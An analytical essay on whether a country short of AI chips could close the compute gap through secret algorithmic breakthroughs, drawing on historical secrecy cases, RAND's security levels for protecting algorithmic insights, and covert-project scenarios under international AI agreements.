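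Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much tacit knowledge was worth in 2022. With about $10 million of compute, just four people with a combined two years of experience training large models could have replicated GPT-3. Doing it with about $2 million would have required people and hardware that only the top three to seven AI developers had. Expertise and good hardware together could therefore replace about four fifths of the compute budget. Tacit knowledge is especially valuable to a country short of chips, which has less compute to waste on mistakes.

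Buck is probably right that few large ideas stay secret for long once companies sell products based on them. But a company can have hundreds of small tricks that nobody has bothered to steal or publish, and these may add up to a real advantage. Buck also expects secrecy to increase if AI speeds up research and one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models quickly. Employees might then share less gossip, and rivals would have no product to study.

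### Leaks in both directions

Leaks help a country with less compute keep up, but they also make it harder to get ahead. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a crude measure of knowledge, but the result suggests that companies get some, but not all, of the benefits of their rivals' research.

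With a four-month copying lag, ordinary progress gives a country only a small advantage over its rivals. If one country made every discovery and methods became three times as efficient each year, its methods would be only about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals'. With tenfold yearly progress, they would be about 2.2 times as efficient. To offset a six- to twelvefold gap in compute, a country would need a much larger single discovery or a much longer lag.

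Ideas currently spread more easily from Chinese AI developers to American ones than in the other direction. DeepSeek publishes papers and model parameters, so American developers can start testing its methods the same day. Chinese developers have to learn more from how American products behave, because the leading American companies publish less about how they build them.

DeepSeek has shared its methods for years. If it suddenly stopped, American developers would notice and have a reason to look more closely at its products and try to hire its staff.

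## What it takes to keep an algorithm secret

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. Governments have also hidden discoveries in cryptography, in one case for about 16 years. Old cases like these are the best available evidence on how long determined secrecy lasts, because outsiders can't study an AI secret that hasn't come out.

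### The halt to publishing on nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After other scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, he feared a German bomb and tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing research on fission. He nearly succeeded, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). By early April 1939, two leading British physicists and several American groups had promised to cooperate. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work, agreed.

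Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and that was enough to defeat the plan. They didn't believe that everyone would comply, and they feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. They also believed, because of a mistaken press report, that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

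The war changed people's minds. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government help.

Physicists at Columbia University held back one important result that spring, before the committee existed. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for building a reactor. Fermi thought it was absurd to hide this but agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart says that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.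 The secrecy also misled friendly researchers in Britain, who dismissed carbon too.

The censorship itself was not secret. TIME reported during the war that leading scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that *The Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet nuclear programme. In a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. This report gave a much better idea of what to look for than the missing papers, which showed that there was something to find.

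In June 1945, a month before the first American test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. First, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, make very pure graphite, and build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. Its scientists also had to check everything Fuchs had told them, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. The Soviet crash programme took four years, about as long as the American one.

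Spies were much less help with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on some early American ideas, but these were misleading, and the historian David Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Even so, in November 1955, three years after the first American test, Soviet physicists tested a bomb with features similar to the American design.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that they might not need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way to avoid this step in 1973. In his method, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method for two people to agree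 on a secret key even if others are listening.

Outsiders soon found both methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ kept its own discoveries secret until Britain declassified them in 1997, but it had Cocks's method to itself for only four years and Williamson's for two.

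GCHQ also gained little from these discoveries. As far as the public knows, it never used Cocks's system, because the computers required were too expensive at the time. Companies later built much of the internet's security on the published versions.

Another cryptographic secret lasted much longer. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looking for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. IBM researchers knew about it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. They made the cipher resistant to the attack but, after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), didn't explain how or why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in about 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it.

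The cipher was public the whole time. Anyone could study the tables of numbers that IBM had chosen to block the attack, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them, but for about 16 years nobody published the real reason for the choice. So a developer can sometimes keep an idea secret while using it in a product that everyone can inspect.

AI developers should expect to keep an algorithm secret for less time than IBM did. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, while thousands of well-paid researchers are now looking for ways to train models with less compute. The historical record is also incomplete, because it contains only secrets that eventually came out.

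### Ideas that need no new factories

After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had years of building to do, whereas a rival that steals an algorithm may need only weeks or months of programming and testing. Noema similarly contrasts Chinese companies' struggle to turn blueprints into a commercial jet with their success in software, where they can build directly on other people's work.

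This difference is especially bad for a country short of chips. In 1945 America had both the design of the bomb and the factories to make it, so the Soviet Union had to acquire both. A country with a secret algorithm and few chips has only the equivalent of the design, and its rival already has more chips. If the method leaks, the rival can use it on ten times as much compute as soon as it gets the code to work.

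### Why methods are harder to protect than models

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study, examines what it would take to prevent such leaks. It uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The study builds on an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, the learned parameters of a finished model.

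A model's weights are a large file that a developer can keep on a few well-guarded servers. A training method exists in code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories, so guarding the code doesn't stop a researcher from describing the method in conversation.

A useful trick that fits in a few sentences is harder to keep secret than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would struggle to reproduce from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to the Transformer, is simple enough to leak through one overheard phone call.

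A method is also more likely to become known when more people need it for their work and when more of it shows in the product. Outsiders could easily see that OpenAI had built a reasoning model, but they may not be able to detect a small improvement in training.

Stolen weights give a thief only one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A leaked method is therefore usually worth more to a country with many chips than to one with few.

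The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal such insights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. It asked 20 experts to judge how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. The experts worried most about people. Employees can give secrets away through careless conversation, and a rival can bribe, threaten or recruit them. Some attacks were feasible even for amateurs, because they rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

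These are expert judgments, not counts of thefts. Most of the 20 experts were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so their views on how secrets leak deserve more weight than their views on how much protecting them would slow research.

### RAND's five security levels

The study describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before:

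| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, up to | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Secure logins, encrypted disks, monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, staff monitoring, no personal devices |
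| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, one compartment per person |

The first two levels are close to normal good practice, and the third resembles what defence contractors do. A company would probably need government help to reach the top two, and setting up the buildings and vetting for level 5 could take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that even a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. An algorithm that could offset a tenfold compute gap would surely be a top priority for any rival that knew about it.

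The main defence from level 2 upwards is compartmentalization, which means each person sees only the part of the work they need. The study illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on the company's data team, needs to know how the recipe's benefit depends on the training data.

An employee outside the training team needs part of its recipe. With no protection, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the summary goes through a channel that records the transfer and alerts security staff, because the two teams have never exchanged material before. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a marker that would identify her as the source if it leaked.

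At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two researchers write a summary in reply, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it to her building on a storage device, and two people must be present.

### What the top two levels do to research

At level 4, researchers may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and submit publications for review. Security staff screen them when they leave the secure areas. The company also bans AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers.

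Level 5 bans all remote work on the secret methods, and staff may discuss them only inside approved sites. The company may require people with critical knowledge to live at or near the site, and it admits only people cleared by one country's government. Nobody may break these rules to fix an urgent problem, even if important systems are down.

These restrictions can hinder research. Dr Chen gets an answer to the question she asked, but she can't look through the training team's results and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about. Two teams may also repeat the same failed experiment because neither can see the other's records. The wasted compute is a bigger problem for a developer with few chips than for one with plenty.

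Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining people to one compartment is especially hard in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas. They suggest, for example, separating new model designs from details of the infrastructure that runs models. But some of DeepSeek's largest savings came from engineers who fitted the model's design to the limits of its chips. Strict compartments could therefore hinder the kind of work that DeepSeek, a developer short of chips, has done best.

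AI agents also make secrets harder to keep. An internal assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another, so the company has to restrict what the assistant can see. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents already do several times as many hours of work as people, so restricting them could slow research considerably. But rivals can't hire agents away, so a project that replaced some of its staff with them would have fewer people to watch.

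RAND's study doesn't estimate the total slowdown, but a simple calculation shows how large a slowdown could be worthwhile. With threefold yearly progress and a four-month copying lag, a developer that makes every discovery has an advantage of only about 1.4 times. Now suppose secrecy extends the lag to a year:

| Slowdown in research | Developer's advantage over a rival that only copies |
|---|---|
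| None | 3 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 67% | 1.4 times |

If a rival only copied, secrecy would be worthwhile until it slowed the developer's research by about two thirds. But real rivals also make their own discoveries. If a rival kept making its methods three times as efficient each year without copying, and secrecy halved the developer's research speed, the rival's methods would be 1.7 times as efficient as the developer's after one year and three times as efficient after two.

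Secrecy therefore works better for one large breakthrough than for a developer's entire research programme. A country could put a few dozen people under level 5 protection and let everyone else work normally. That would keep most of the benefit if the breakthrough were self-contained, but not if it depended on many small improvements from other teams.

### What AI companies do now

The leading American companies have become more secretive since 2023, but apparently remain far below level 5. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* (2023) describes a new Google policy that let researchers publish AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its products. Google was concerned that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said the same year that his company had been "wrong" to share its research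 so openly.

Both companies reportedly went further in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in April that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. In July it reported that OpenAI had reduced the number of employees with access to new algorithms and kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 2 to 4, although outsiders can't tell how strictly the companies apply them.

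Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for much more in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China in algorithms if they could protect their secrets, a lead that could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He therefore considered protecting them more important than export controls on chips. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers.

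Aschenbrenner thought companies could fix much of this quickly. Trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy a firm's advantage. He estimated that only dozens of people at each AI company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Stopping a determined Chinese intelligence operation would be much harder and require government vetting, secure buildings and isolated data centres.

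He also explained why companies wouldn't do this by themselves. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security falls behind its American competitors. If they all accept it, none loses ground to the others, and the United States keeps most of its lead over China. The 10% is his illustration, and RAND's description of level 5 suggests that the real figure could be far higher.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for the next generation of AI to China within 12 to 24 months, so by about June 2026. He expected reinforcement learning to be among them. Chinese developers did build reasoning models with reinforcement learning well before that date, but not necessarily because of a leak. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1, and its method was simple enough to discover independently.

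So Aschenbrenner was right that America wouldn't keep this breakthrough to itself, but better security at OpenAI might not have changed that, because releasing the product revealed the most useful clue. Trading firms can profit from a strategy without showing it to customers, so they don't have this problem.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

AI companies have recently begun to restrict access to some algorithms for reasons other than competition. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers that an internal Claude model wrote about lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they reported to the US government but did not publish.

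In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, from 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause in their cryptography research, although the *New York Times* had reported a few days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

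The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

The history of public-key cryptography supports her, and AI may shorten how long such a secret lasts. Google DeepMind announced in early November that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA, the system Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1977. At least three companies' models can therefore do this kind of work. The joint statement also confirmed to everyone else that there are weaknesses to find.

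Secrecy may still work here because the companies need to keep the attacks quiet only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. A country that relies on a secret training method to make up for a shortage of chips would have to keep the method secret for as long as the shortage lasts.

### Secrecy in the country with fewer chips

A government can protect a secret in ways a company can't. It can forbid researchers to travel, require approval for their papers, stop foreign companies from hiring them and imprison people who leak. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

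Travel bans on AI researchers can protect their tacit knowledge by making it harder for American companies to recruit them or question them at conferences. But the bans can't protect published methods, and DeepSeek has continued to publish its own, most recently with V4.1-Flash in September 2026.

Withholding the papers too would hurt Chinese developers, because they build on each other's published work. For example, Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 model closely on DeepSeek-V3. Open releases also attract users abroad and researchers at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

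If a Chinese company also hid its breakthrough from the rest of China, it could use the method only on its own chips. With a ninefold gap between the countries, an American company with a third of America's compute has 15 times as much as a Chinese company with a fifth of China's. Pooling all of China's compute in one project would reduce that gap to threefold, but it would mean bringing in engineers from several companies, any of whom could leak the method.

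Secrecy can also reduce the number of chips a developer can safely use. Chinese companies have rented many of their chips in foreign data centres, where the operator, its suppliers or the local government might learn something about the code. A very cautious project would use only chips inside China and would avoid American coding assistants for the same reason.

### Using a breakthrough without revealing it

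A method that nobody uses is easy to hide but has little value, just as Cocks's system had little value to GCHQ. How much a developer reveals depends on how it uses the method.

Selling a much more capable model reveals the most, because every rival can see that something new is possible. Selling an ordinary model that costs much less to run reveals less, because the developer can charge the usual price and limit the model's speed, and outsiders will have trouble telling that its costs have fallen. Keeping the savings would give the developer more money for chips, but it would give up the customers that a lower price could attract.

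The developer could also keep the improved model for its own researchers or for the government. Rivals would have no product to study, but the developer would earn nothing from customers and learn nothing from how they use the model. A state could cover the lost income. A hedge fund like the one behind DeepSeek could in principle profit from trading with a better model without revealing how the model works.

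The kind of breakthrough also affects what the developer can safely publish. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see a new network structure, but usually not a better way of choosing training data or scoring answers. A Chinese developer that kept such a method secret could still release open models and publish papers about everything else. That would avoid the silence that Flyorov noticed, although people would still be suspicious of a model that was too good for its known training compute.

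Leaving out only the important part can reveal which part is important. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project. An early version included a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors, but the editors removed that sentence from a later version. The Russian translation contained it word for word. Soviet readers had evidently compared the versions, and the deletion would have shown them which sentence mattered.

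## How large a breakthrough would have to be, and how long it would have to stay secret

A country that wants to overtake a rival with R times its compute needs an exclusive gain of more than R. To get a sense of how hard that would be, we can convert the gain into months of progress by the whole field. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every T months, then:

months of progress = T × log₂(R)

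Closing a gap of 8 to 1, for instance, takes three halvings. This calculation and the ones that follow use round numbers for illustration and are not published estimates.

### The size of the gain

A T of 8 months is close to the main published estimate for pretraining. A T of 3.6 months corresponds to Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, which is a tenfold improvement every year.

| Compute ratio | Roughly whose gap this is | Months of progress, T = 8 | Months of progress, T = 3.6 |
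|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | America and China, low estimate | 21 | 9 |
| 10 | America and China, high estimate | 27 | 12 |
| 18 | America and China in 2030, if Washington enforces its controls strictly | 33 | 15 |
| 51 | OpenAI and a much smaller developer, such as DeepSeek | 45 | 20 |

The last ratio is the least certain, because DeepSeek doesn't publish how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a ratio of 51 would mean DeepSeek had about 33,000.

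Faster progress in the field shortens the follower's lag in months but doesn't reduce the gain it needs to catch up. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a tenfold algorithmic gain, whether the field takes one year or two to produce one. Reasoning models provided a gain of about that size, so another invention as large would just about close a tenfold gap if only the follower had it. Closing an 18-fold or 51-fold gap would take a larger invention, or several of that size at once.

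The follower needs a gain larger than R, because the leader has secrets too. If the follower gets each of the leader's improvements four months late, closing a tenfold compute gap takes a 14-fold gain when algorithms improve threefold a year, and a 22-fold gain when they improve tenfold.

Scale-dependent improvements are riskier for the follower. If a new method's value grew with compute as the Transformer's did, a tenfold gain at the follower's scale would be a 24-fold gain at the leader's. The follower would catch up at first, but if the leader then copied the method, the gap in effective compute would be 24 to 1, wider than the original 10 to 1.

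Export policy can change the required gain as much as research can. The Council on Foreign Relations found that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would get an amount of computing power it couldn't make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The sale would roughly double China's stock and so roughly halve R. Halving R saves the follower T months of progress, so if T is 8, the sale would replace about eight months of the whole field's research.

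### How a lead can disappear before it is useful

Suppose a Chinese developer discovers a method that makes its compute 20 times as effective, and its American rival has ten times as much compute. The Chinese developer immediately has more effective compute than its rival, but it still has to train a model with the new method before it has a better one.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a very large training run takes 100 days. They point out that developers first have to run experiments and trial runs at increasing scale, which takes time however many chips they have. If the tests take two months and the final stages of training three weeks, the new model is ready about six months after the discovery.

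Suppose the American developer needs four months to produce its own version once it learns of the method, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI announced o1. Then:

months of lead = month in which the rival learns of the method + 4 − 6

| When the American developer learns of the method | When it has its own version | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the discovery | Month 4 | None (America is two months ahead) |
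| Month 2, during the tests | Month 6 | None |
| Month 6, when the model comes out | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Month 14, after eight months of secret use | Month 18 | 12 months |

In this example, a leak in the first two months prevents any lead. A developer that keeps the method secret until it releases the model gets a lead of only four months, because rivals learn from the release what to look for. To get a full year, it has to use the finished model for eight months without letting rivals find out how it works, which probably means not selling it.

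A rival with stolen code could take less than four months, because DeepSeek had to work out OpenAI's method for itself. But a rival that didn't understand why the new model was better could take much longer.

The follower can also lose its lead without a leak if the compute gap widens. A 20-fold algorithmic gain against a tenfold compute gap would put it ahead by a factor of two. In Rhodium Group's strictest scenarios, the gap grows from 12 to 1 in 2027 to 17 to 1 in 2030, or about 12% a year, and at that rate the lead would last six years. If China's compute stock instead stopped growing while America's rose 3.3-fold a year, the lead would last seven months, and the follower would spend six of them preparing its model. With a 15-fold gain in that case, the follower would never get ahead, because the widening gap would cancel its advantage before the model was ready.

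China makes its own chips, so its stock is unlikely to stop growing completely. Still, a country that suddenly lost its foreign supply would have to use a breakthrough quickly.

### Pooling a country's chips

The best objection to these calculations is that they may use the wrong R, because a state could pool its companies' chips in one project.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The central estimate is 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A Chinese project with all of it would not have needed better algorithms to make up for a compute gap with OpenAI at that time.

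The comparison is already out of date. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, and even if it grew only threefold a year after that, it would have passed 2.8 million around June 2026. If the leading American company has three times as much compute as all of China, a project that pooled China's compute would need a threefold gain to catch up. That is 13 months of the field's progress if T is 8, or 6 months if T is 3.6. Pooling could therefore reduce the breakthrough needed from one as big as reasoning models to one that a good laboratory might plausibly make every few years.

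Pooling might not take many chips away from customers. A companion analysis from ChinaTalk, with the same title, estimates China's compute from demand instead of supply. It adds the chips that serve users to a training cluster of about 128,000 H100 equivalents, for a minimum total of 558,000. It then assumes that the whole stock is only 20% utilised, because many chips are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online, and this raises the estimate to 2.8 million. If a government could bring half the unused capacity into one project, the project would have about nine times as much compute as that training cluster.

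The 20% comes partly from conversations with people in the industry, so it only weakly supports the total. Many of the unused chips are probably also hard to combine. A large training run needs fast connections between similar chips, but China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia and Huawei chips in many places. The government also can't move rented chips in foreign data centres into a national project.

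Pooling also has drawbacks that R doesn't include. Companies would lose chips they use for experiments, so China would have fewer independent teams looking for the next breakthrough. Many more engineers would need to know the secret. And if the project took chips from public services, people would notice.

America could pool its chips too. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute, which would bring larger training runs about a year sooner. If America spent the same share of its economy on the project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year, they think the project could have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. That is nearly ten times ChinaTalk's figure for all of China, though they assume ample political support and no war over Taiwan.

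Even if China matched the best American model, it would have fewer chips left to run it, the disadvantage that RAND stressed. Pooling makes it larger. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one:

| Compute each side spends on training | America has left | China has left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 41 to 1 |

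After the training run, China could use its chips to serve customers again, and the ratio would return to 9 to 1. But if it wanted to stay at the frontier, it would soon need the chips for the next run. Taking chips away from customers could be worthwhile if the goal were to build one very capable model, for example for the military, but probably not if the goal were to use AI throughout the economy.

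### A covert project under an agreement

A project hidden from international inspectors would have a much larger shortage of compute. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement called Plan A between the United States and China to slow AI development. The scenario shows what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do, not what it predicts they will do. Both countries put their chips in data centres that the other can inspect, and AI companies have to publish their research. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They wait until 2040 to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Without a deal, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence around 2030.

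Neither country trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if one of them cheats. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips this way.

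In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it has hidden about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029. Under the sizing formula, this 400-to-1 gap corresponds to 69 months of progress if T is 8 months, or 31 months if T is 3.6 months.

However, the hidden project only has to reach a dangerous level of AI that everyone else has agreed to stay below, not overtake the whole world. Its compute is better compared with that of the leading companies before the deal, which had about 30 times as much, according to a comment from the AI Futures Project in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

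One reader asked why the hidden project would still need more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is one of the main drivers of progress. The equation from Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests that a 30-fold compute shortage would make the hidden project's research 4.6 times slower if it had as many human researchers as a leading company. If AI did all the research, the hidden project would also have 30 times less labour, and its research would be 30 times slower. One year of work would take between 4.6 and 30 years, so a decade is plausible.

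This leaves out algorithms that the project could copy. Suppose it can train a dangerous model once published methods are 30 times as efficient as they were before the deal. That takes about three years if those methods improve threefold a year, and 13 years if they improve by only 30% a year. Plan A tries to get most of its progress from building more data centres instead of finding better algorithms, because the cheating country can copy an algorithm it reads about but would still have to obtain its own chips.

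A rule that companies must publish their research therefore gives any hidden project each new method, but it also gives companies less reason to look for new methods, because they can't keep them from competitors. A co-author of the plan has conceded that this weaker incentive doesn't slow algorithmic progress enough by itself, and that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

### Whether inspectors would find it

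The AI Futures Project estimates about a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It thinks the agreement is much more likely to fail in other ways, and estimates about a 50% chance that it collapses or becomes much weaker by then. Both figures depend heavily on judgment. In the scenario, confidence that no hidden project exists also grows over time because of expected new technology, including reliable lie detectors.

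Half a million chips would be hard to hide in one place, because they would use about 700 megawatts if they all ran at once, based on Berg and Ho's figures for H100 servers. A government could spread them over several sites, or put them in factories that already use a lot of electricity. Besides checking power use, inspectors could look for the engineers, suppliers and guards a project of this size needs, any of whom might talk.

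Smuggling already makes it hard to count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives low and high estimates of smuggled chips that differ by more than twice the hidden stock in the scenario. But smugglers have been evading one country's export controls, while under an agreement both governments would, at least officially, help inspectors.

Technical work cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares AI agreements with the 1963 nuclear test-ban negotiations, in which the two sides could not agree on how much verification was enough. It argues that their positions were political judgments, not findings from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive inspections.

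### Objections to the plan

Some critics worry about an algorithm so efficient that a few hidden chips would be enough to catch up. One reader asked how the AI Futures Project's model accounts for a hidden project that builds brain-like AI. The reply was that such leaps seem rare with far less compute than the frontier uses. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the deal wouldn't lead them to try much harder.

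That is a reasonable argument for a low probability, but Plan A has to last for a decade, and millions of expert-level AI systems would be working for part of that time. Although the agreement would restrict what they could work on, human researchers' failure to find such an algorithm is weaker evidence that those systems would fail too.

Another objection is that Plan A allows data centre construction to continue. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this "dry tinder", because the chips could be used for dangerous research if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project's answer relies partly on deterrence, since each country could destroy the other's chips if the other broke the agreement.

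One critic would rather have governments destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to train frontier models again after a breakdown. The AI Futures Project considers this plausible but points out that a hidden project would gain more of an advantage if everyone else stopped. Over a decade, a project with 100,000 chips could make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and end up with the most capable AI in the world, whereas it would have little advantage in a world full of monitored AI.

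The critic replied that spies would probably discover the project and that most of its chips would fail within about five years. A country needs a smaller secret breakthrough to catch up if its rivals are allowed to run fewer chips.

### Restricting research as well as chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to limit both inputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times as many operations. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

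The proposal therefore also restricts research. The draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It covers research on more capable or more efficient frontier models, training methods for consumer hardware or scattered chips, AI designs beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. That includes almost everything a country short of chips would want to discover. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

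In a post about covert projects, MIRI explains that limits on chips aren't enough because about two thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²² operations. Researchers could have made them without reaching the monitoring threshold. Developers would still need larger runs to check that a new method works at scale. For monitored chips, MIRI suggests a list of approved methods. Developers would submit their code for any run above the threshold, and inspectors would check it for methods that aren't on the list.

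A hidden project could still do those tests on its own chips. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring. The high end would make the hidden project as large as the one in Plan A, while the low end would give it one-fiftieth of that compute. The number should fall over time as chips wear out, though nobody has a good estimate of how quickly.

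MIRI also proposes monitoring people. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current speed. Governments could put auditors in AI companies, just as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

This part of the proposal looks dated because it assumes that people do most of the research, while OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its human researchers. MIRI acknowledges that AI systems that do research would make verification harder. Watching 500 people would do less to stop a project that had capable AI systems doing research. Inspectors would also have to monitor what AI systems do, and they couldn't see the systems a hidden project was running.

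MIRI also admits that it hasn't settled on a precise definition of restricted research. A rule against research that makes AI more efficient could cover a lot of ordinary computer science. In America it might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. The US government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The question arose in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but it later dropped the case.

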